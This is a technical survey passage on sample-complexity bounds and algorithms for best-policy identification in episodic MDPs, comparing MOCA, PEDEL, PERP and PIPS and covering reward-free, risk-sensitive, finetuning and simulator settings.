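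For the bound based on rewards, the candidates differ only in X and Y, which they rarely reach, so their visitation differences are small: 2ε for each of the two relevant actions in X and ε for each of the two in Y. But the explorer can use actions 2 and 3 to visit these states in every episode. With the best exploration, Σ d²/ρ is (2ε + 2ε + ε + ε)² = 36ε², and dividing by the squared gap cancels ε². With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 36 × 2.12 ≈ 153 episodes, however small ε is. The published calculation gives at most 15 instead of 36, because it divides by the visits to each state rather than to each state-action pair, but the conclusion is the same.

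Now keep the rewards fixed and swap the two small probabilities, so that action 1 leads to X with probability ε and to Y with probability 2ε. The other candidate becomes the right answer. The two MDPs differ only in the outcome of action 1 in the start state, where the divergence is

2ε ln(2ε/ε) + ε ln(ε/2ε) = ε ln 2 ≈ 0.69ε.

The algorithm must therefore play action 1 at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/(0.69ε) times on average. Narang and colleagues round the divergence up to ε and state the bound as ln(1/(2.4δ))/ε.

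| ε | Bound from rewards | Bound from transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 153 | 306 |
| 0.001 | 153 | 3,059 |
| 0.0001 | 153 | 30,589 |

The bound grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because the useful observations are rare but informative. Each time action 1 leads to X or Y, the agent in effect sees the toss of a coin with bias 2/3 in one MDP and 1/3 in the other. The algorithm needs at least about nine such tosses on average, and at most a fraction 3ε of its episodes provide one. If it must always return the better candidate, however small the difference, both probabilities need only move to just past 1.5ε in the alternative MDP. That change is about four times harder to detect, so the bound at ε = 0.001 rises to about 12,500 episodes.

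Al-Marjani and colleagues' theorem holds on this MDP, but it is far from tight. The exploration that minimizes its formula plays action 2 in two thirds of the episodes and action 3 in the rest. An agent that explored this way would learn the rewards in X and Y efficiently, but because it never plays action 1, it would never learn which of the two states that action reaches more often.

The example depends on actions 2 and 3. Without them, the agent can reach X and Y only through action 1, so learning the rewards there also becomes slow. The bound from rewards is then 24 ln(1/(2.4δ))/ε, or about 51,000 episodes at ε = 0.001, well above the bound from transitions. Narang and colleagues prove more generally that when actions don't affect transitions, an algorithm can match the complexity based on rewards up to powers of H, logarithms and terms that matter less for small ε. The powers of H disappear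 in the special case of contextual bandits.

### Explorer against adversary

To include both sources of uncertainty, we can allow the alternative MDP to change rewards and transitions together. Kone and Jamieson state the resulting bound for exact identification in episodic MDPs with a unique optimal policy:

E[τ] ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ))/Γ,

Γ = max over ρ, min over M′, of Σ ρ_h(s, a) · KL_h(s, a).

KL_h(s, a) is the divergence between the reward distributions of M and M′ at step h, state s and action a, plus the divergence between their next-state distributions. The minimum is over all alternatives M′ in which M's optimal policy is not optimal. The bound follows directly from the formula for histories. For every alternative, the expected visit counts times the divergences must sum to at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), and dividing the visit counts by E[τ] gives ρ.

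Γ is the information the agent gains per episode against the alternative that is hardest to exclude. It is also the value of a two-player game in which an explorer chooses how to explore and an adversary, knowing that choice, picks the alternative that produces the least evidence. Suppose two arms are 0.5 apart and the explorer plays the better one 90% of the time. The adversary then makes most of its change to the other arm, the information per episode is 0.01125, and the bound is about 188 episodes. The best choice is to play each arm half the time, which raises the information to 0.03125 and lowers the bound to the 68 episodes found earlier.

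In Narang and colleagues' example, the full game leads to a very different exploration policy. Suppose ε = 0.001 and the algorithm must return the better of the two candidates. If we treat the changes to the MDP as small, the explorer should play action 1 in about 90% of its episodes, to learn where it leads, and divide the rest between actions 2 and 3. The bound is then roughly 15,000 episodes. The adversary also mostly changes where action 1 leads.

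The explorer's problem is much easier than the adversary's. Against a fixed alternative, the explorer can solve an ordinary planning problem on M, with the divergences as rewards, by working backwards from the last stage. The adversary must search a set of alternatives that is not convex, because a policy's value contains products of transition probabilities from successive stages. A search that improves its answer step by step can therefore stop at an alternative that is not the hardest one. If the alternatives differ from M only in their rewards, the adversary can solve the problem for each competing policy exactly with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

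Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere had earlier derived a game of this form in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, for discounted rewards and a single unbroken trajectory. They separate two kinds of constraint. Information constraints set how much evidence the algorithm needs against each alternative, and are the same as with a generative model. Navigation constraints restrict ρ to frequencies that an agent can produce by moving through the environment. A learner with a generative model has no navigation constraints, so it could take half of its samples in a state that an agent can rarely reach.

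Γ also limits how fast a Bayesian agent can become certain of the optimal policy. Suppose the agent updates a posterior distribution over MDPs after every episode. Kone and Jamieson prove that, however it adapts its exploration, the posterior probability that the truly optimal policy is not optimal falls no faster than e^(−Γt) after t episodes, in the limit of large t. In the two-arm example, each tenfold reduction in that probability therefore takes at least about 74 episodes, the same number that a tenfold reduction in δ adds to the lower bound.

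## Can an algorithm reach the bound for each particular MDP?

An algorithm is known to reach the bound in one case, when it must return the exact optimal policy and δ goes to zero. The expected number of episodes used by Kone and Jamieson's algorithm then matches ln(1/(2.4δ))/Γ, the bound from the game between explorer and adversary. For ε above 0, or at ordinary confidence levels, the best upper bounds on the number of episodes still exceed the known lower bounds by large factors.

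The algorithms that reach the worst-case bound do not reach the bound for each particular MDP. Most of them explore by playing policies that might earn a high reward. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) proves that on some MDPs, exploring this way takes arbitrarily more episodes than necessary to identify a good policy.

### When a bad action is the best way to learn

Their example has two stages. In the start state, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to a common state with probability 1 − p and to a rare state with probability p. Action 2 earns nothing and always leads to the rare state. In both later states, action 2 earns a reward of 1 with probability ½. Action 1 does so with a slightly higher probability, ½ + Δ₁ in the common state and ½ + Δ₂ in the rare one.

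The optimal policy plays action 1 everywhere. To identify it exactly, the agent has to learn which action is better in the rare state, even though the optimal policy seldom goes there. With p = 0.001, Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the change-of-measure argument shows that the agent needs about 420 visits to each of the two later states. An agent that always starts with action 1 reaches the rare state once in 1,000 episodes on average, so it needs about 420,000 episodes. If it starts with action 2 half the time, the same argument gives a requirement of only about 840 episodes. A few episodes are enough to show that action 2 is a bad first action, but the agent should keep playing it because it is the quickest way to the rare state.

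Wagenmaker and colleagues call an algorithm low-regret if its expected regret over K episodes is at most C₁K^α + C₂, for some α below 1. With Δ₁ = Δ₂, each start with action 2 adds exactly 1 to the regret, so the algorithm can afford at most C₁K^α + C₂ of them. It therefore visits the rare state at most pK + C₁K^α + C₂ times on average. When the required number of visits is large enough, most of them have to come from the term pK. The two rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are

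- for any low-regret algorithm, at least log(1/δ)/Δ₁² + log(1/δ)/(pΔ₂²);
- for their own algorithm, MOCA, at most log(1/δ)/Δ₁² + log(1/δ)/Δ₂².

The theorem holds however the learner analyzes the data from the low-regret algorithm, so a cleverer recommendation rule can't make up for the missing data on the rare state.

How much this matters depends on how low the regret is. An algorithm that may have a regret of √K could start with action 2 about 319 times in its first 101,000 episodes, which would give it its 420 visits. Standard optimistic algorithms often have regret that grows only as log K, which allows far fewer such starts. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms designed for identification, which include BPI-UCBVI, have the same weakness. Algorithms that only play actions that might still be optimal have it too.

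This example matters only for very small ε, because a wrong action in the rare state lowers the policy's value by only pΔ₂ = 0.0001. The contrast is sharper in a second example from the same paper, where the best first action leads to one of S states with probabilities of about ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, while S poor first actions each lead to one of these states with certainty. For ε down to 2^(−S), a low-regret algorithm needs at least on the order of S log(1/δ)/ε episodes, and with S = 20, 1/ε can be as large as a million. MOCA finds the optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in S, however small ε is.

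### MOCA and PEDEL

Like the fixed-budget algorithm BREA, MOCA works backwards from the last stage, comparing the actions in each state and eliminating those that do clearly worse. To reach the states it has to test, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and runs a low-regret algorithm on that reward. Low regret is useful here because the artificial reward measures exploration rather than performance on the task.

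With W_h(s) for the largest probability of reaching state s at stage h and Δ_h(s, a) for the value gap, both as in BREA's bound, MOCA's complexity is

Σ_h min over ρ, max over s, a, of min{1/Δ_h(s, a)², W_h(s)²/ε²} / ρ_h(s, a) + H²·|OPT|/ε².

OPT is the set of (stage, state, action) triples for which W_h(s)·Δ_h(s, a) is at most 3ε. The number of episodes is at most this complexity times H² log(1/δ), up to other logarithmic factors, plus a term of order 1/ε.

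Because of the factor W², MOCA spends few episodes on states that hardly affect the result. If no policy reaches a state with probability above 0.01, each visit takes at least 100 episodes on average. But a mistake there matters only 1/100 as much, so the agent can tolerate errors 100 times larger and needs only 1/10,000 as many visits. Overall, the state needs 1/100 as many episodes as one the agent can always reach. In the worst case the complexity is H³SA/ε², which matches the lower bound for stage-dependent transitions, so the extra H² makes MOCA's guarantee H² times that bound.

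MOCA's weakness is that value gaps can be small in states that no good policy visits. PEDEL, from Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, uses policy gaps instead. It starts with a list of candidate policies. In each round it halves its error tolerance, explores so as to estimate the value of every remaining policy to that accuracy, and deletes the policies that are too far behind. For tabular MDPs, Al-Marjani and colleagues give its leading complexity as

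H⁴ Σ_h min over ρ, max over π, of Σ p^π_h(s, a)² / (ρ_h(s, a) · max(Δ(π), ε, Δ_min)²),

where Δ_min is the gap of the second-best policy, or zero if several policies are optimal.

MOCA runs in polynomial time, but PEDEL has to store and compare as many as A^(SH) deterministic policies. For the tree example with S = 18, A = 2 and H = 30, that is 2⁵⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁶² policies, which is too many for any computer even though the MDP is small.

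### Estimating differences between policies

Two policies often agree almost everywhere, and then much of the work of estimating their values separately is wasted. PERP, the algorithm of Narang and colleagues, first learns how one reference policy behaves, then estimates how each of the others deviates from it. Apart from logarithms, the two main terms of its guarantee are

H⁴ Σ_h min over ρ, max over π, of Σ (p^π_h(s, a) − p*_h(s, a))² / (ρ_h(s, a) · max(Δ(π), ε)²)

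and

H · max over π, of U(π)/max(Δ(π), ε)².

The first term has nearly the form of the lower bound for unknown rewards. The second term accounts for the episodes needed to learn which states the reference policy visits. U(π) is defined over an episode in which the agent follows the optimal policy. Each stage contributes the squared difference in expected future reward between π's action and the optimal policy's action, calculated as if the agent followed π from the next stage on. U(π) is the expected sum of these squares.

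In the previous section's example, the two candidates differ only in two rarely reached states. Their rewards differ by 1 in states that they reach with probability 3ε, so U = 3ε and U/ε² = 3/ε. This has the same order as the lower bound from unknown transitions, whereas PEDEL's complexity is at least 1/ε². At ε = 0.001, 3/ε is 3,000 and 1/ε² is one million. However, PERP's guarantee also has a third term, a polynomial in S, A and H divided by ε^(5/3), so the guarantee as a whole does not reach the 1/ε rate. At the same ε, 1/ε^(5/3) is 100,000.

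Kone and Jamieson describe the complexities of MOCA and PEDEL as generally not comparable. Two small MDPs, both with ε = 0.001, show why.

In the first MDP, each episode has one stage and starts in one of 100 equally likely states. Each state has two actions whose mean rewards differ by 0.5. In the second MDP, the agent chooses among 101 first actions. One earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a single action. Each of the others earns nothing and leads to its own state, which has two actions whose mean rewards differ by 0.001. The best reward at the second stage is the same in every state. The table gives the main terms without powers of H or logarithms.

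| MDP | MOCA | PEDEL | PERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random starting states | 800 | 48,000 | 1,700 |
| 100 bad first actions | over 200 million | 2 million | 350 |

In the first MDP, a policy that is wrong in one state has a gap of 0.5/100 = 0.005. PEDEL estimates the value of that policy to about this accuracy, including its rewards in the 99 states where it agrees with the optimal policy, whereas MOCA and PERP only compare the two actions within each state. In the second MDP, MOCA looks for the better action in each of the 100 states that follow a bad first action. PEDEL and PERP can rule out every policy that goes there because each has a gap of at least 1. The number of episodes PEDEL needs still includes a term of order 1/ε² because it estimates the value of the optimal policy to within ε.

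PERP avoids both problems in these examples, but it still has to enumerate the policies.

Tirinzoni and colleagues have a more complete answer for deterministic transitions. Their algorithm, EPRL, eliminates actions, so it needs no list of policies. According to Kone and Jamieson, its sample complexity scales with the sum of the inverse squared gaps of the suboptimal actions the agent can reach, and is within a factor of order H² of the lower bound for deterministic MDPs. The second MDP in the table is deterministic, and this sum is about 300 when computed with return gaps. The guarantee does not extend to random transitions.

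### How close PEDEL comes to the 2023 bound

Let C_LB be the coefficient of ln(1/δ) in the 2023 lower bound for unknown rewards, and C_PEDEL the complexity given above. Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that

C_PEDEL ≤ 8H⁵ · C_LB + 4H⁶/max(ε, Δ_min)².

The multiplier does not contain S or A, so apart from its dependence on the horizon, PEDEL adapts to the MDP almost as well as any algorithm could. But the powers of H are large. For H = 30, 8H⁵ is about 194 million, and the additive term is 2.9 billion at ε = 1 when several policies are optimal.

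Some additive term is unavoidable for PEDEL. For any policy and any exploration, the sum of p²/ρ at a stage is at least 1, so C_PEDEL is at least H⁵/max(ε, Δ_min)², even when C_LB is small. The additive term is not a problem when the near-optimal policies differ enough, because C_LB is then large too. For example, if two near-optimal policies both reach the same state with certainty and take different actions there, C_PEDEL is at most 8H⁵(H + 1) times C_LB.

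Al-Marjani and colleagues observe that PEDEL seems to be designed for ε of at most order H/(SAH)^(3/2), which is about 0.0008 in the tree example. For larger ε, the algorithm can need up to SAH times the number of episodes implied by C_PEDEL. C_LB excludes the episodes needed to learn the transitions, so an algorithm can't always come close to it. Narang and colleagues conclude from their example that both the 2023 lower bound and PEDEL's upper bound are loose.

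Al-Marjani and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an algorithm with polynomial running time could nearly match their bound. Their earlier algorithm, PRINCIPLE, runs in polynomial time because it replaces the list of policies with linear constraints on visitation distributions. But it optimizes its exploration for a cruder measure of uncertainty than PEDEL does, so its sample complexity is worse. In bandits, efficient algorithms can match the instance-dependent bound, so a negative answer would have shown that MDPs are harder in this respect.

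### PIPS draws its opponents at random

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS (Policy Identification via Posterior Sampling), avoids the list of policies by drawing random MDPs. Each episode has four steps.

1. Estimate the MDP from the data so far, and compute its optimal policy π̂ by working backwards from the last stage.
2. Draw random MDPs from a posterior distribution until π̂ is not optimal in one of them. This MDP is the challenger.
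3. Play an episode with the current exploration policy.
4. Set an artificial reward for each stage, state and action, equal to the divergence there between the estimated MDP and the challenger. Adjust the exploration policy to earn more of this reward.

The posterior combines a normal distribution for each mean reward with a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probability vectors) for each set of transition probabilities. PIPS inflates, or widens, this posterior by multiplying every visit count by a factor η below 1. If an action has led to the good state 60 times and the bad state 20 times, and η = 0.1, PIPS samples from the posterior as if the counts were 6 and 2.

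Without inflation, step 2 would soon take too long. Suppose two arms have means of 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent has pulled each 500 times. Fewer than one in 100 trillion draws from the ordinary posterior would reverse their order. With inflation at η = 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, about one draw in ten would.

These steps amount to playing the game that defines Γ. PIPS plays the adversary by drawing an alternative from the inflated posterior, which gives each alternative a weight that falls exponentially with the evidence against it. This avoids searching for the hardest alternative, which is a non-convex problem. The weighting rule is the same as in exponential weights, an established method for playing repeated games. The explorer updates its policy by a similar method, and over many episodes both sides approach their best play.

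PIPS also sets aside some episodes for forced exploration. In episode t, with probability t^(−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1, it picks a stage, state and action at random and tries to reach them. For γ = ½, this takes about 200 of the first 10,000 episodes. These episodes keep a poor early estimate from leading the algorithm to ignore part of the MDP.

### When PIPS stops

The algorithm stops when it has drawn a set number B of MDPs in a row and π̂ is optimal in all of them. A rough calculation shows why this can give the best possible number of episodes. After t episodes of near-optimal exploration, each draw produces a challenger with probability of about e^(−ηΓt). PIPS sets B at about e^(η ln(1/δ)), ignoring smaller factors. All B draws are likely to agree with π̂ once B·e^(−ηΓt) is below 1, which happens when

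t > ln(1/δ)/Γ.

The inflation factor η cancels, so it makes the draws cheaper without changing the leading number of episodes. Kone and Jamieson prove that

E[τ] ≤ ln(1/δ)/Γ + o(ln(1/δ)),

where the last term becomes negligible relative to ln(1/δ) as δ goes to zero. The leading constant is exactly that of the lower bound. They also prove that, under PIPS, the posterior probability that the true optimal policy is not optimal falls at the rate e^(−Γt), the fastest that any algorithm can achieve.

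Kone and Jamieson report that the algorithm needs O(S²AH) computation per episode, the same as standard algorithms that estimate the transitions. In the tree example, S²AH is 19,440, compared with PEDEL's 4 × 10¹⁶² policies. The O(S²AH) figure covers drawing and solving one MDP. An episode can need several draws, and the algorithm needs B draws at the end, so the total computation also depends on how quickly it finds challengers.

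The theorems assume that ε = 0, that rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1, and that the optimal policy is unique. Taken literally, uniqueness excludes any MDP where the optimal policy never visits some state that has two actions, because the policy is optimal whichever action it takes there. The exact-identification bound of Al-Marjani and colleagues allows such ties.

### Experiments

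Kone and Jamieson tested PIPS on three MDPs:

- a version of the second example of Wagenmaker and colleagues, where the agent has to take poor first actions to reach some states quickly;
- RiverSwim, a chain of eight states with H = 10, where the agent must keep moving right to reach a high reward at the far end;
- a combination lock with ten states, three actions and H = 10. The right action moves the agent forward with probability 0.99, and any wrong action sends it back to the start.

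The only reward in the lock is at the end, and an agent that acts at random reaches it in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes.

The experiments compared PIPS with BPI-UCBVI and two algorithms that explore by randomizing. PSRL draws an MDP from the posterior and plays its optimal policy, while SSR randomizes estimates of future reward. The main measure was the fraction of runs in which the recommended policy was exactly optimal after a given number of episodes. The results are averages over 64 runs according to the captions, or 50 according to the text. PIPS had its largest advantage on the first MDP. This is expected from the conflict between regret and identification, since all three competitors mostly play policies that might earn a high reward.

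All the algorithms ran without a stopping rule, so the experiments measure how soon each algorithm recommends the right policy, not its sample complexity. The experiments also omit MOCA, PEDEL and PERP, so they don't show how PIPS compares with other algorithms designed to adapt to the MDP.

### Positive ε and moderate confidence

PIPS shows that the answer to the 2023 question is yes for exact identification as δ approaches zero, provided that its assumptions hold and it can make the number of draws it needs. The bound it matches is stronger than the one in the question, because Γ also accounts for unknown transitions.

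When ε is above 0, the algorithm also has to choose which acceptable policy to certify, and in the earlier two-arm example the wrong choice multiplied the number of episodes by about 120. Kone and Jamieson sketch a version of PIPS that picks one acceptable policy and keeps working on it as long as it looks acceptable, much as Sticky Track-and-Stop does for bandits. They describe its guarantees as suboptimal. Under their proposed stopping rule, the algorithm stops when it finds a policy that is ε-optimal in every drawn MDP, and checking for such a policy may again require listing all the policies that currently look acceptable. They leave finding an efficient and optimal algorithm for this case as an open problem.

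At moderate confidence, the guarantees of PIPS don't give a usable number of episodes, because the o(ln(1/δ)) term is not given explicitly in terms of S, A and H. The correctness proof is also asymptotic. It bounds the error probability by about δ as δ goes to zero, but doesn't guarantee an error probability below 5% when δ = 0.05.

Wagenmaker and colleagues aimed at finite δ and ε, arguing that algorithms built to match the exact constant as δ goes to zero are usually impractical. MOCA's guarantee holds at δ = 0.05, but its lower-order term contains log³(1/δ) and eventually exceeds the leading term if δ shrinks while ε stays fixed. Wagenmaker and colleagues show how to reduce the log³(1/δ) factor to log(1/δ) · log log(1/δ). PERP's guarantee also holds at finite δ, but it contains the logarithm of the number of policies. In the tree example that logarithm is 374, while ln(1/δ) is 3.0 at δ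 = 0.05, so at that confidence level the logarithmic factor depends almost entirely on the size of the MDP.

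## Which assumptions would change the bounds?

The worst-case bound of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² assumes that the agent knows the rewards or sees them while exploring, that its goal is a high expected total reward, that it has no advice about good policies, and that it can learn only by playing whole episodes. The proof uses each assumption at a particular step, so we can change one at a time and see how the bound changes.

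### Rewards revealed after exploration

Designers often adjust a reward function many times before an agent behaves as they want. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) study an agent that explores once without seeing rewards, and must then return an ε-optimal policy for any reward function a user supplies, without playing another episode. They prove that this takes on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, even with stage-independent transitions. That is S times the bound for a single known reward function.

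In the waiting-state MDP, the only unknown for each action in a leaf is the probability of reaching the good state. In Jin and colleagues' construction, each unknown action leads to one of 2n final states, so it has 2n − 1 unknown probabilities. For one reward function, the agent needs only a weighted average of these probabilities, but to be ready for every reward function, it has to learn nearly the whole distribution.

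A simplified version, with a safe action not in their paper, shows why this takes more episodes. Suppose an unknown action leads to each state in one half of the final states with probability (1 + x)/2n, and to each state in the other half with probability (1 − x)/2n. We call the likelier half the action's pattern. Two random halves share about n/2 states, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that a much larger overlap is very unlikely, so we can list at least e^(n/32) patterns with any two sharing at most 5n/8 states.

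For each pattern on the list, define a reward function that gives 1 in the pattern's states and ½ + 5x/16 for the safe action. The unknown action is worth ½ + x/2 if the rewarded pattern is its own, and at most ½ + x/8 otherwise. It is therefore better than the safe action for exactly one of these reward functions, and the wrong choice loses at least 3x/16. If ε is below 3x/32, the agent's answers reveal the pattern.

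This changes the numerator of the lower bound. The usual proof compares two environments, and separating them requires ln(1/(2.4δ)) of information from the history. Here the proof compares N = e^(n/32) environments. By Fano's inequality, identifying the right one with probability 1 − δ requires at least (1 − δ) ln N − ln 2 of information, which is proportional to n. Each trial of the action provides about x²/2 of information, and x can be proportional to ε, so the number of trials is at least of order n/ε². With x = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 18,800 trials for 6,400 final states and 190,000 for 64,000.

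Jin and colleagues use reward functions that depend only on the state, which makes the pattern harder to recover from the answers, but they obtain the same rate. With A unknown actions, the rate becomes nA/ε². They then place n copies of the problem at the leaves of a binary tree, all leading to the same 2n final states. A reward of 1 at a chosen leaf makes every near-optimal policy go there with probability at least one half. This is because the distributions are so close to uniform that the choice of leaf changes later rewards by at most ¼. Each episode tests one action in one leaf, so the n copies need on the order of n²A/ε² episodes, where n is proportional to S. The final states give reward at every remaining stage, which adds the usual factor of H².

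Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, extend the bound to stage-dependent transitions and obtain

Ω(H³S²A/ε²).

They let the agent wait in the first state and give every leaf new distributions at each stage. The reward functions pay for waiting until one of H/4 possible stages, then for reaching a chosen leaf. Leaving at any other time loses at least 1. There are now about H/4 copies of the earlier problem, and an episode provides data on only one of them. This confirms a conjecture by Li, Yan, Chen and Fan, and matches the upper bound from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* up to logarithmic factors. (One of the theorem's conditions, A ≥ C log₂S, is probably a misprint for H ≥ C log₂S, which the tree needs in order to fit into an episode.)

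The reward-free theorem covers ε only up to the smaller of 1/5 and H/48, whereas the bound for best-policy identification holds up to H/24. The theorem also fixes the error probability at ½, so it has no log(1/δ) factor. But a reward-free algorithm can solve best-policy identification with known rewards, so the best-policy identification bound applies to it too. Together, the two bounds give a lower bound of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² for ε in the range that both cover.

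The additional factor of S disappears if the reward function comes from a known class whose size is polynomial in S, A and H. The agent then needs accurate estimates for only that many functions, which adds only a logarithmic factor. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for this case needs on the order of H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In the tree example with S = 18, A = 2 and H = 30, the first term is larger when ε is below about 0.002. The best earlier guarantee had H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε as its second term, so its first term is larger only when ε is below one in a billion.

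### A risk-sensitive objective

So far the value of a policy has been its expected total reward. The entropic risk measure replaces this with

V = (1/β) ln E[e^(βX)],

where X is the total reward in an episode. A positive β gives extra weight to high totals and a negative β gives extra weight to low ones. Suppose a policy earns 0 or 16 with equal probability. Its expected total is 8, but its entropic value is about 14.6 for β = 0.5 and 1.4 for β = −0.5.

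*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* proves its lower bound by changing the probabilities at the leaves of the waiting-state MDP. Let G be the largest total reward possible in an episode. When β is positive, every triple in the reference MDP leads to the good state with probability e^(−|β|G)/2 instead of ½. When β is negative, every triple fails to lead there with that probability.

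A success this rare still matters because it multiplies e^(βX) by e^(βG). With β = 0.5 and G = 16, success has a probability of about one in 5,960 but contributes about a third of E[e^(βX)]. For ε = 0.1, the alternative MDP raises this probability at one triple to about one in 4,500. The agent has to detect this change in the frequency of a rare event, which takes hundreds of thousands of visits to each triple.

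For δ ≤ 1/16 and small enough ε, the theorem gives an MDP on which

E[τ] ≥ (SAH/1650) · (e^(|β|G) − 1)²/e^(|β|G) · m/(e^(|β|ε) − 1)² · ln(1/δ),

with m = 1 for positive β and m = e^(−2|β|ε) for negative β. In the tree example, G is 16, the number of rewarding stages. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound grows as follows.

| β | Episodes needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 61,000 |
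| 0.5 | 2.2 million |
| 1 | 1.6 billion |

As β goes to zero, e^(|β|G) − 1 approaches |β|G and e^(|β|ε) − 1 approaches |β|ε, so β cancels and the bound becomes SAHG²/(1650ε²) · ln(1/δ). Since G is at least H/3 in this MDP, the bound is again of order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε². The construction also reduces to the original, since the probability at each triple approaches ½ and the increase in the alternative approaches 2ε/G.

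The same paper introduces Entropic-BPI, which adapts the exploration and stopping rules of BPI-UCBVI. The algorithm builds its confidence bounds on e^(βV), because this exponential can be computed by averaging over the next states, while the entropic value V is not itself an average of the next states' values. It stops when the width of the bounds is small compared with the estimate.

For small enough ε, its guarantee has the same dependence on S, A and ε and the same exponential dependence on G as the lower bound, with log(3SAH/δ) in place of log(1/δ) and an extra factor close to 1. The dependence on H matches less closely because the omitted logarithms include the square of ln(e^(|β|H)), which equals (|β|H)². The guarantee also has a secondary term with e^(|β|H) in place of e^(|β|G). In the tree example with β = 1, this exponential is larger by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, so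 the leading term dominates only for ε well below one in a million.

### Starting from a good policy

An agent may start with a policy that already works fairly well, perhaps one that imitates a human expert. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, measure how useful such a reference policy μ is by comparing its visitation distribution with that of an optimal policy π*. They define C* as a number such that

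p^π*_h(s, a) ≤ C* · p^μ_h(s, a)

at every stage, state and action. If C* = 5, the reference policy reaches every place the optimal policy visits at least a fifth as often. C* = 1 means that the two policies have the same visitation distribution.

Choosing actions at random usually gives a very large C*. Suppose the best route in the tree example waits until stage 10. A random policy follows this route only if it picks the right action nine times while waiting, three times in the tree and once in the leaf. The probability of this is 1/2¹³, so C* is 8,192 even though there are only two actions.

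For C* ≥ 2 and ε ≤ 1/12, Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

H³S · min(C*, A)/ε².

The lower bound applies to any algorithm that can run the reference policy, play any other policy, or combine the two. The hard MDPs in its proof have no waiting state or tree. Each episode starts in a random one of S bandit states. At each of the first H stages, the agent stays in its state with probability 1 − 1/H, and otherwise moves to a good or bad state, where it remains. When it moves, one action leads to the good state with probability ½ + τ, and the others do so with probability ½. The good state gives a reward at each of the H stages in the second half of the episode. The best action can differ at every stage and state, so each MDP contains HS bandit problems.

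The best action is always among the first K actions, where K is the smaller of A and C* rounded down. The reference policy picks uniformly among those K, so the agent can ignore the other A − K actions but gets no information about which of the K is best. The rest of the proof is the usual argument with K arms in each bandit instead of A. With 100 actions and C* = 5, the bound is 20 times smaller than without the reference policy.

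The theorem bounds the expected gap after a fixed number of episodes, so it has no log(1/δ) factor. It also implies a lower bound for PAC algorithms. Every policy in these MDPs has a gap of at most 12ε, so an algorithm that returns a policy within ε/2 of optimal with probability at least 23/24 has an expected gap of at most ε. The theorem's lower bound therefore applies to that algorithm, up to a constant factor.

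Two simple methods together match the bound up to logarithmic factors for small ε. If C* is below A, the agent can play only the reference policy, then choose a policy from the data using pessimistic estimates, which penalize rarely tried actions. Xie and colleagues' algorithm for this needs on the order of H³SC*/ε² episodes for ε below H^(−2.5), or about 0.0002 for H = 30. If C* is larger than A, the agent can ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch. In the worst case, no combination of the two methods reduces the order of the number of episodes needed.

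To choose correctly, the agent must know whether C* is below A, but C* depends on the optimal policy it is trying to find. Without a guarantee that C* is small, the best action might be one that the reference policy never takes. An algorithm that must be correct in that case still has to test every action, so the original bound applies. The reference policy helps because the guarantee on C* removes alternative MDPs from the class.

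A combination can do better if the reference policy is good only up to some stage h*. Xie and colleagues' hybrid algorithm uses the reference policy to reach stage h*, explores the later stages optimistically, and then learns the early ones from the reference policy's data. With C the analogue of C* for the first h* stages, it needs on the order of

(H²h*SC + (H − h*)³SAC²)/ε²

episodes for small ε, up to logarithms. For H = 30, h* = 27, C = 2 and A = 20, this is about one tenth of H³SA/ε². Playing the reference policy for 27 stages and acting at random for the last three could raise C* by a factor of 20³ = 8,000.

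### Querying a simulator

A query to a generative model returns one transition, while an episode contains H of them, so a fair comparison counts transitions.

On the waiting-state MDP, a simulator reduces the number of transitions needed by a factor of H. The agent still has to test every triple, but each 30-stage episode contains only one informative transition, which a simulator can sample with one query. The 11,324 episodes needed at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 contain about 340,000 transitions, while the lower bound for a simulator on the same MDP is 11,324 queries.

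Other MDPs don't allow this saving. In the bandit states of Xie and colleagues, a query has the same 1 − 1/H chance as an ordinary step of returning "stay", which reveals nothing about the best action. Their proof limits the total number of visits to bandit states to H per episode. If we count queries instead and drop the reference policy, the same calculation gives a lower bound of

H⁴SA/(4608ε²)

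queries, H times the corresponding bound in episodes. The 2023 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs no more transitions than this, up to logarithmic factors, so a simulator does not improve the worst-case order.

A simulator removes the difficulty of reaching states, which can matter a great deal on a particular MDP. In the earlier example from Wagenmaker and colleagues, suppose we delete the action that leads directly to the rare state. An agent that plays episodes then needs about 420,000 of them to learn which action is better in that state, but 420 simulator queries provide the same data.

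The saving is limited when ε is positive, because rare states also have little effect on a policy's value. As in MOCA's bound, a state that no policy reaches with probability above W needs on the order of W²/ε² samples, which take W/ε² episodes to collect, so the simulator reduces the count by a factor of 1/W. If W is small enough, the state needs no samples at all. At each stage, Jin and colleagues ignore every state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such state-stage pairs, and reaching one changes the return by at most H, so together they change a policy's value by at most ε/2.

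A simulator doesn't remove the exponential term for risk-sensitive agents. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* reports that Mortensen and Talebi proved a lower bound exponential in |β| times the effective horizon for generative models with discounted rewards. The agent can query a critical state as often as it likes, but the decisive outcome is still rare.

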